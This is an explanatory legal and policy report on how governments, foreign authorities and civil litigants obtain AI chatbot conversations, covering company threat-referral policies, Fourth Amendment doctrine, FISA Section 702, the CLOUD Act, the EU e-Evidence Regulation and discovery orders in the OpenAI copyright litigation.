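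Canada had no clear law on what an AI company must do when it detects danger, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short. In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). There has also been a court fight over unsealing the shooter's chat logs.

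At the end of October, OpenAI announced further changes for all users. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

### What six companies tell their users

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) compares the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. It starts from contextual integrity, the theory that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, so sending it to a new recipient or using it for a new purpose needs its own justification. The paper develops eight criteria, mostly by analogy with the rules that let therapists, doctors and communications companies break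 confidentiality to prevent harm, and applies seven of them to 27 company documents.

A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A company can depart from a "presumptive" criterion under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. Meeting a "recommended" criterion adds protection.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such risks |
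| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent harm |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A person decides, on facts in the chat, using factors the company has published | Required | Only OpenAI commits to human review, and no company publishes the deciding facts |
| A suitable recipient, so that self-harm cases do not go to police | Recommended | Only OpenAI excludes self-harm |
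| The minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft mentions limiting the amount |
| Separate control over using the chat to punish the user | Recommended | Outside the comparison, because it is a task for the state |
| Notice of the rules beforehand, and of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI explains the whole procedure, and no company promises notice afterwards |

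Three authors rated the documents independently and agreed on 41 of 48 items. But OpenAI's good marks depend on how the raters resolved a conflict between two of the company's documents. Its safety notice describes a narrow threshold, while its privacy policy allows much broader sharing, for example to protect its property, and the company does not specify which prevails. The raters at first gave weight to the broad policy, then decided that the specific notice should govern. If the privacy policy governs, no company limits referrals to imminent threats to life. Whichever document governs, the study still finds that no company publishes the deciding facts or promises notice afterwards. The study covers only what companies publish, so a company with vague terms may still be careful in practice.

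Anthropic's terms are much vaguer than OpenAI's safety notice. They cover serious harm to people or property and leave the decision to disclose to the company's "sole discretion". In September 2026 a Florida woman told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She could not have learned from Anthropic's published terms which messages would lead to a report.

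Her case also shows why Cheon and colleagues treat punishment as a separate step. Some laws against threats are written for threats that another person received or could see, and it is unclear whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review a referred chat before the state punishes someone for the chat itself. Prosecutors could still use the chat in the ordinary way as evidence of other crimes. The distinction is sensible because once police have established that nobody is in danger, the emergency is no longer a reason for them to have the conversation.

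### Should companies report more?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the strongest argument for a lower threshold. OpenAI staff had already found and read the chats, and the company now accepts that it should have reported them. Banning a user does not stop them from carrying out a plan. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later, but police could have combined the chats with anything else they knew about the shooter.

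OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and believes they are disrupting violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they involved, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. As support, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his prompts without ChatGPT's replies.

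The referral may well have prevented a murder, but the case also shows how a mistaken referral could harm someone. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators could not tell whether the man was answering the chatbot's questions or playing along with a story. Sending only part of an exchange generally protects privacy, but in a case like this it can remove the context that would clear someone.

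False reports are likely because violent plans are rare. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is planning an attack, and that the software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. It would flag about 720 real planners and 80,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but a lower threshold for reporting means passing on more doubtful cases, and police will visit some people who only wrote a short story or vented their anger.

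Referrals may also deter people from seeking help. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. That is only indirect evidence about chatbots, and it would be useful to know whether people confided less in ChatGPT after August 2025.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open about their decisions and governments should not push them to report more users. Cheon and colleagues would keep the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target, with an exception for concrete preparations such as buying a weapon or scouting a location. That seems a reasonable compromise, but it might not have led to a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. Public reports about the banned account describe scenarios involving gun violence,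 and OpenAI's reviewers saw no credible planning.

Better figures would help settle the dispute. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat.

### When a company's scan becomes a government search

A company that scans its users' chats and reports what it finds is usually outside the Fourth Amendment, which does not restrict private searches. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had seen, but would need separate justification to go further.

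A company becomes the government's agent if officials direct its search or encourage it strongly enough. Courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company was mainly trying to help police or had its own purposes. In *Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user for their own business reasons. Their duty to report child sexual abuse material did not make them government agents, because the law did not require them to search for it.

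This limits what Congress can safely require. If it ordered chatbot companies to scan for violent plans, defendants could argue that every scan was a warrantless government search. Government pressure on a single company could raise the same problem. If an American official had made Solomon's request that OpenAI recheck a year of flagged messages, it would have looked much like government direction.

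Without a warrant, police must also limit their search to what the company saw. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email with a known image of child sexual abuse. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was acting as part of the government and had gone beyond AOL's search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four images that no employee had viewed for that report. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open them.

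The Second Circuit took the same view in *Maher*, but the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have let officers open matched files without a warrant, reasoning that a reliable match already shows what a file contains.

That reasoning does not extend to most flagged chats. A match identifies a copy of a known file, while a classifier only estimates that a new conversation is about violence. An officer who opens a flagged chat that no employee has read learns almost everything about it by reading it. If a reviewer has read one thread, police can normally read that thread without a warrant. Under *Ackerman*, they should still get a warrant for the rest of the account, even if the company has already sent it.

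In a real emergency, police may search without a warrant. The limits in *Ackerman* and *Wilson* therefore matter most after the danger has passed and officers are looking for evidence.

### Buying the data

An agency may be able to buy information that it would otherwise need legal process to demand. A private company that lawfully receives non-content records from a chatbot provider could sell them to the government. Advertising and analytics firms that receive conversation titles and prompts from chatbot websites could also be a source, though the researchers who measured those leaks did not trace the data to a broker or an agency.

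US immigration and border authorities have already bought phone location data from brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it purchased. The argument for buying data without a warrant is that the government does not compel a willing seller to do anything. *Chatrie* weakens this argument for records that users reasonably regard as their own, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether a purchase is a search, because police in that case had used a warrant to make Google produce the data.

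The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying from brokers the records that they would need a court's approval to demand from a provider. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own agencies, but its law does not apply to federal agencies.

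## National security demands and requests from other countries

US agencies that investigate spying, terrorism or smuggling can demand data from chat accounts under separate laws, sometimes without a judge's approval. Foreign governments also seek chats, because most of the big chatbot companies are American but have many users abroad.

| US tool | Who approves it | What the government needs | What it reaches in a chat account |
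|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation | The user's name, address and length of service, but no chats |
| Administrative subpoena | The agency itself | Relevance to an inquiry that a particular statute covers | Basic account details, such as name, login IP addresses and means of payment |
| FISA order | A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Chats and everything else |
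| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under rules the same court reviews each year | A foreign target, believed to be abroad, who is likely to have foreign intelligence | Chats and everything else |

### Demands that no judge signs

18 U.S.C. § 2709 lets the FBI send national security letters to communications companies. The statute mentions "electronic communication transactional records", a term that could be read broadly, but in 2008 Justice Department lawyers read the statute as covering little more than a customer's identity, length of service and billing records. The FBI can usually forbid the company to tell the customer about the letter, although the company can make the government justify the secrecy in court.

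Section 2709 applies to electronic communication services and does not mention remote computing services, the category of the Stored Communications Act that fits chatbots better. A chatbot company could therefore argue that the FBI has no power to send it a national security letter under that section. No company is known to have made this argument.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the FBI issued about 8,900 to 11,200 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025. Those letters contained 29,000 to 37,000 requests a year, because one letter can cover several accounts. The figures do not show how many letters went to AI companies.

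Administrative subpoenas cover more ordinary subjects. Congress has given many agencies the power to issue them, including the Drug Enforcement Administration for drug cases and Homeland Security for customs cases. An agency could misuse this power for other purposes. In 2017, US Customs and Border Protection used a law about import records to demand that Twitter identify the person behind an account that criticised the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the demand the next day.

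If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, so objecting can bring the demand before a judge. A company that complies without reading the demand carefully gives up that protection on the user's behalf, and the user may never know.

### FISA orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a special court, which now has 11 federal judges. It normally hears only the government's side and keeps its orders classified. For an individual order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power, such as a state or terrorist group, or an agent of one. A criminal warrant instead requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

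The court issued or refused 278 such orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets. Of these, 49 were "US persons", a group that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies. In January 2025 the court refused an FBI application because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor.

FISA also lets the government demand business records. This power once covered "any tangible thing", but part of it expired in March 2020. In most new investigations, the government can now use it only for transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, which leaves out chatbot companies.

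### How Section 702 works

Section 702, enacted in 2008, does not require a court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules agencies will follow. Once the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the certification, the government has up to a year to send directives to companies and name the accounts it wants. Analysts choose the targets, and Justice Department lawyers check the choices later.

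The targets must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States, but they need not be suspected of wrongdoing. "Foreign intelligence information" includes information about a foreign country that relates to US foreign affairs, so a German trade official who drafts a negotiating position with ChatGPT could be a lawful target. In 2025 the court approved a new certification on drug trafficking, alongside those on foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

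Section 702 covers AI companies much more clearly than the Stored Communications Act does. Its definition of a provider includes both electronic communication services and remote computing services, so a chatbot company qualifies under either label. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications, but excluded places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. No published ruling applies the definition to an AI company, but a provider would have trouble arguing that it falls outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge in their transparency reports that the government can use FISA to request content.

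The collection can include the words of Americans who communicate with a target. This is common with email but should be rarer with chatbots, because most chats have only one human participant. It could still happen in a group chat, or if a target's chatbot reads a mailbox containing messages from Americans.

The FBI can then search the collected data for an American's name or email address without a warrant, though agents need a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It made 7,413 such searches in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the 119,383 it made in 2022. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in Brooklyn found that warrantless searches of this kind had violated the Fourth Amendment. She admitted the evidence anyway because the agents had acted in good faith.

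### Whether Section 702 is still in force

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because the transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, the court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, which keeps the programme running until March 2027.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey their directives and are still protected from lawsuits when they do. A company can challenge a directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can hold the company in contempt if it refuses to comply. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, Yahoo disputed that it still had to comply and lost.

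The government can probably still send a first directive to a newer AI company that had received none by 12 June, because the transition rules also preserve the certifications under which the government issues directives. The company might argue otherwise, and no court is known to have decided the question.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target after March 2027. That would be a very large change, since the government targeted 349,823 people and groups under Section 702 in 2025. The government says information from the programme supports over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*.

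Supporters want to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want agencies to obtain a court order before searching for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that this requirement would not protect users outside the United States. Congress was not known to have settled the matter by early December.

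### What the published figures hide

OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 national security demands in the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives a range of 0 to 99 for 2024, published after a one-year delay. Federal law allows companies to publish only ranges like these, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected Twitter's claim that it had a First Amendment right to publish more precise numbers.

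OpenAI may therefore have received no secret demands at all, or more than three times as many as the criminal demands for content it received in the same six months. Readers also can't tell whether any secret demands were letters for a name or directives for years of chats.

At most 249 accounts were affected, so OpenAI's users can have been only a tiny share of the Section 702 programme in late 2025. That may change, because criminal demands for chats have grown quickly since then.

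Criminal trials provide little more information. The government must notify defendants when it intends to use evidence from FISA surveillance. It gave notice in six proceedings in 2025, none of which involved Section 702. Investigators may have used Section 702 only for intelligence, or they may have used it for leads and built their cases on other evidence.

### The CLOUD Act and the treaty route

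In 2013 US agents served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 the Second Circuit held that the Stored Communications Act did not reach data stored abroad. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider subject to US law must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are. Investigators still need the same warrant or order as before, but paying such a provider to store chats in Frankfurt does not keep them out of reach of US courts.

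The CLOUD Act also makes it easier for foreign governments that have an agreement with the United States to obtain chat content. The Stored Communications Act normally bars US companies from giving that content to foreign police, even if a foreign judge has ordered it. A country without an agreement has to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. Its prosecutors send a request to the US Justice Department, which asks a US judge for a warrant under the American standard of probable cause. The two governments then pass the evidence back to the prosecutors. In 2013 a presidential review group put the average wait at about ten months.

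A country with a CLOUD Act agreement can send its own order directly to the company, and no US judge reviews it. The UK's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. No agreement with Canada or the European Union is known to be in force. The agreements cover serious crime, and the foreign government may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that the UK had sent US companies more than 20,000 requests in two years, nearly all for live interception, and that the United States had sent 63 to British companies. The imbalance is unsurprising because Britain has few companies whose data American investigators want.

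Non-content records, such as a user's name and IP addresses, are easier to obtain. The Stored Communications Act bars companies from volunteering them to a "governmental entity," but that term covers only US agencies, so an American company may give them to a foreign police force. Each company sets its own conditions. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* requires valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, except in emergencies.

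### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect on 18 August 2026, lets an authority in one member state send a European Production Order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. The *e-Evidence Hub*, run by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, confirms that the regulation applies.

| | Identifying details, such as a name or an IP address | Chat content and most other usage records |
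|---|---|---|
| Who can order them | A prosecutor or a judge | A judge, or another authority with a judge's approval |
| For which crimes | Any crime | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences such as child sexual abuse |
| Deadline | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

A European Preservation Order requires a company to keep data for 60 days, and the issuing authority can extend this by 30 days. Companies that disobey a European Production Order or Preservation Order risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover.

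An authority seeking content must normally notify the country where the company has its office or representative, and that country can object on limited grounds. The authority need not give notice if the crime took place in its own country and the suspect lives there. MacSouverain's French blog post *Ton fournisseur de mail a dix jours pour te livrer* (2026) warns that data can therefore change hands without a judge in the user's own country. This is true when another state issues the order, but in a purely domestic case a judge in the user's country must approve any order for content.

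The system is in force but incomplete. A companion directive requires companies to name an office or representative to receive the orders, and some countries were late to write it into national law. Portugal published its law only in August 2026 and gave companies six months to appoint someone, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Many orders will go to Ireland because many large technology companies have their European offices there.

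The Regulation may also not cover every chatbot. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. ChatGPT may well be covered because it has group chats and saves users' history. A chatbot that keeps nothing after the conversation ends is probably not covered.

An order from either the EU or the US can conflict with the other's law. An EU order for content can require a US company to make a disclosure that the Stored Communications Act forbids. The company can object, and if the authority insists, a court in the ordering country weighs the two countries' interests and may still uphold the order. Conversely, Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if the demand rests on an international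 agreement such as a treaty. A US warrant served directly on a company has no such basis, so the company needs some other ground in the GDPR for sending the data.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

Neither country has a general third-party doctrine. In the UK, the Human Rights Act requires the authorities to have a legal basis for interfering with private correspondence and to act proportionately, even if a company holds the record. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life where police had obtained the name behind an IP address without a court order. British courts must take that court's rulings into account.

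British police can get stored chats with a production order from a judge. If the provider is in the United States, they can seek an overseas production order, which relies on the CLOUD Act agreement and normally gives the company seven days to comply. Intelligence agencies and some police forces can also use an interception warrant, which a minister usually signs and a judicial commissioner must approve. An independent office authorises most police requests for non-content records, so a British officer may need outside approval for details that an American agency can demand with its own subpoena.

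Canada's Supreme Court has rejected the American approach more directly. In *R v Spencer* (2014), police in Saskatoon had an IP address linked to child sexual abuse images and asked the internet provider, without a warrant, whose it was. The court held unanimously that the request was a search because it connected a named person to anonymous activity online, but still allowed the evidence.

In *R v Bykovets* (2024), the court went a step further, ruling five to four. Calgary police investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor store had obtained the buyer's IP addresses from a payment company without a warrant. The majority held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy even in an IP address itself, because it can lead to so much other information about them. The dissenters thought an IP address alone revealed almost nothing, and American courts have mostly taken the same view.

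Canadian law protects the privacy of IP addresses, so it should clearly protect chats too. Police ordinarily need a production order, which a judge can grant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that an offence has taken place and that the records will provide evidence of it. These orders are harder to enforce against a company in California because US law bars the company from handing over content without a warrant or a treaty request. US law makes an exception for emergencies, which is how OpenAI could contact Canadian police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

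### A user in Munich and a provider in California

Suppose Lena, a German citizen in Munich, uses a chatbot run by a California company, which stores European chats in Frankfurt. German and American police suspect her of running a fake online shop that cheated customers in Bavaria and Ohio.

The FBI can ask a US judge for a warrant for Lena's chats. As a foreigner abroad, she generally has no Fourth Amendment rights, but the Stored Communications Act and the provider's policy do not depend on her nationality. Storage in Frankfurt makes no difference if the California company controls the data. The company could object that the warrant conflicts with the GDPR. But the CLOUD Act's procedure for such objections protects only the laws of countries that have CLOUD Act agreements with the US, and Germany has none, so the judge would have wide discretion to enforce the warrant. Section 702 should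 not apply, because ordinary shop fraud is not foreign intelligence.

The German prosecutor can order the company's European representative to hand over Lena's name and login addresses within ten days, and US law does not forbid the company from complying. A German judge must approve an order for her chats. Fraud is serious enough for such an order because it carries up to five years in prison in Germany. If the representative is based in Ireland, the prosecutor need not notify Ireland, because Lena lives in Germany, provided the crime also took place there.

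The company may then refuse because the Stored Communications Act bars it from disclosing the chats. It could try to avoid the conflict by arguing that an Irish subsidiary holds them and that the American statute does not apply to it. That argument is awkward because the company has just given the same chats to the FBI on the basis that its California headquarters controls them. If the German court upholds the order, the company must break either German or American law.

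The prosecutor could still use the treaty and wait months for an American judge to approve a warrant, but it would probably be quicker to get a German search order for Lena's flat and read the chats on her laptop.

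## Civil lawsuits and court-ordered retention

Private lawsuits can also make chats available to a government. A judge may order a provider to keep conversations it would otherwise delete, and police with a warrant can then demand them. People involved in a lawsuit may have to save their own chats and give them to an opponent, who is often free to show them to the police.

### The order to keep deleted chats

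The largest example is the copyright litigation against OpenAI in Manhattan federal court, which combines 16 lawsuits by The New York Times, other newspapers and many authors. The news organisations allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and wanted its logs as evidence. OpenAI was deleting some of those logs, often at users' request.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep all its chat logs. She asked whether it could set aside the chats of users who had requested deletion, or anonymise them. By May the company had not said whether it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The developer Simon Willison noted that the order covered temporary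 chats and replies sent to business customers' software, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days.

The preservation order was meant to establish whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. At a hearing on 27 May, she assured the company that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)).

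On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires the company to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also preserve new logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites.

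An American who deleted a chat in July 2025 therefore cannot assume it is gone, and nothing in the agreement stops police from serving a warrant for it. The agreement would not have required OpenAI to keep a chat that a user in Munich deleted on the same day. Police are not known to have obtained any of the retained chats, but an officer who knew about them could mention them in a warrant.

### Twenty million conversations

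The plaintiffs also wanted to read chats that users had not deleted. In July 2025 they asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs accepted, but in October OpenAI proposed to search the sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matching conversations.

On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. OpenAI (2025) then argued in a letter to Wang that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs.

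Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that chats that do not reproduce an article are still relevant because they can help show whether ChatGPT's use of the plaintiffs' work was fair. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough privacy. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he also rejected OpenAI's claim that Wang had to choose the least burdensome method.

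The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore contains none of the deleted chats that OpenAI had to preserve. The plaintiffs soon wanted those too (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

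This production gives the plaintiffs' lawyers copies of conversations that OpenAI's warrant policy does not control. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) does not protect those copies either, because a law firm is not a provider. If a grand jury subpoenaed them, the outcome would depend largely on where the dispute arose. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, normally lets a protective order prevail over a grand jury subpoena, while the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits enforce the subpoena despite the order. Investigators would still have trouble finding a particular person among chats without names, although people sometimes identify themselves in what they type.

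### What "voluntarily submitted" is worth

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010). Prosecutors had tapped the phone of the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam and given him the recordings for his criminal trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then asked for them in its civil case. The Second Circuit held that the judge in the civil case should have waited for a ruling on whether the wiretaps were lawful, and should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations.

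Stein thought the privacy interests in the Rajaratnam case were much stronger. Rajaratnam's callers did not know that anyone was recording them, whereas ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (Stein, quoted in Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep the logs.

A prosecutor could quote this because it sounds like *Miller* and *Smith*, but Stein was applying the test for civil discovery, the process by which parties obtain evidence from each other. Under that test, a judge asks whether the material is relevant and whether the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. Privacy is one consideration among several, whereas under the Fourth Amendment a reasonable expectation of privacy is usually enough to require a warrant.

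Stein also gave users' privacy some weight. Wang had called their interests "sincere", and Stein upheld her order partly because of the safeguards. If he had applied the third-party doctrine, the users would have had no constitutional interest to weigh. The contrast with a secret wiretap shows only that typing to a company is more voluntary than having police listen in, which is also true of sending an email through NuVox.

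His ruling also came almost six months before *Chatrie* weakened arguments from voluntary disclosure. His remark should therefore carry almost no weight in a Fourth Amendment case. It might appeal to a judge who already thinks chats are like bank records, but the judge would still have to explain why a rule for a sample of chats without names in a civil case should govern a police demand for one person's whole account.

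### Why litigants ask the user

The SCA usually prevents private litigants from getting chat content by subpoenaing the provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court held that the Act blocked Apple's subpoena to the email provider of a website that had published leaked plans for an unreleased Apple product. Apple was trying to identify the leaker. If courts find that the Act covers chatbots, a husband in a divorce could not use a subpoena to get his wife's chats from OpenAI, though he might still get non-content records that identify an account.

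A provider must still follow the Stored Communications Act when it is sued. In *Viacom v. YouTube*, the court refused to make YouTube, the defendant, produce its users' private videos. That decision raises the question of how OpenAI could lawfully hand over 20 million chats, since removing a user's name does not change the contents of a message. Judge Stein's reported reasons concern relevance and privacy, so his ruling is weak support for the view that the Act leaves chats unprotected.

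Litigants can avoid the problem by asking the user for the chats. Under the federal rules, a party must produce relevant documents in their "possession, custody, or control", and Colorado Lawyer argues that this includes a chat history the user can open or export. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the court held that the city controlled text messages stored by its pager company because the city could ask for them, and ordered it to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas made a litigant consent to his email provider disclosing his stored messages.

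The wife in the divorce would also have to stop deleting relevant chats once she reasonably expected a lawsuit. If she destroyed them to keep them from her husband, a federal judge could tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to her, and many state courts have similar powers. Keeping the chats also leaves them available to police who later get a warrant. Her husband, as a private person, could give police the copies he receives, unless a protective order forbids it.

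Government agencies can also use civil procedure to get chat logs. The SEC cannot get search warrants, but it can subpoena a trader for his own chats or request them after suing him. The trader knows about the demand and can object to it, whereas a suspect usually cannot object to a secret warrant served on his provider.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooter's logs

Chats can also become public through court filings. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence in federal court in California. OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed.

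On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket request to withhold the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found the request "particularly inappropriate" because news coverage, including two *Mother Jones* articles that autumn, had already revealed many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions for advice on making explosives and other weapons, but not for sexual material. How ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor is a central issue in the lawsuits.

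OpenAI had cited the SCA, British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation in Canada. Corley was unconvinced by the privacy law and the investigation because neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, adds that this finding also covered the second account the shooter opened after her ban.

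This appears to be the first time a federal judge has ruled on an argument that the Act covers ChatGPT, so lawyers will cite it, but the ruling is narrow. As a federal judge in the same district explained in *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a party that wants court records sealed must overcome a strong presumption that they are public, and vague claims of harm are not enough. OpenAI failed to meet that burden, which is not a holding that chats fall outside the Act. The Act also restricts what providers disclose and does not obviously govern what a court does with its own files.

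OpenAI's argument would have protected users' privacy in general, but the company also had an interest in hiding what its chatbot had told a future killer. The user herself had died and could not support either side.

Corley set the release for 8 December, so the full logs were not yet public on 5 December. Once they are public, police anywhere can read them without legal process. British Columbia's position is also unusual because a government is arguing about a person's chats as a civil plaintiff, without having to show a judge probable cause.

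The same presumption of public access limits users' protection in the copyright litigation. The judge noted in the *Bartz* order that citing a protective order is not enough to seal a document. New York's federal courts apply a similar presumption. If the plaintiffs attach some of the 20 million conversations to an important motion, OpenAI may have to justify keeping each one secret.

### Preservation as a seizure

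Some lawyers think preservation itself can violate the Fourth Amendment, even if nobody reads the chats. The Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possessory interests in it. Kerr argues that a provider that copies an account for the police acts as the government's agent and takes away the user's control over the data. He would normally require probable cause, or at least reasonable suspicion, but would let police freeze an account briefly while they apply for a warrant.

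*Illinois v. McArthur* (2001) supports that compromise. Police had good reason to think a man had hidden marijuana in his trailer, and they kept him from entering it alone for about two hours while an officer got a warrant. The Supreme Court found this reasonable. By contrast, a preservation request under the SCA needs no evidence and can last for months.

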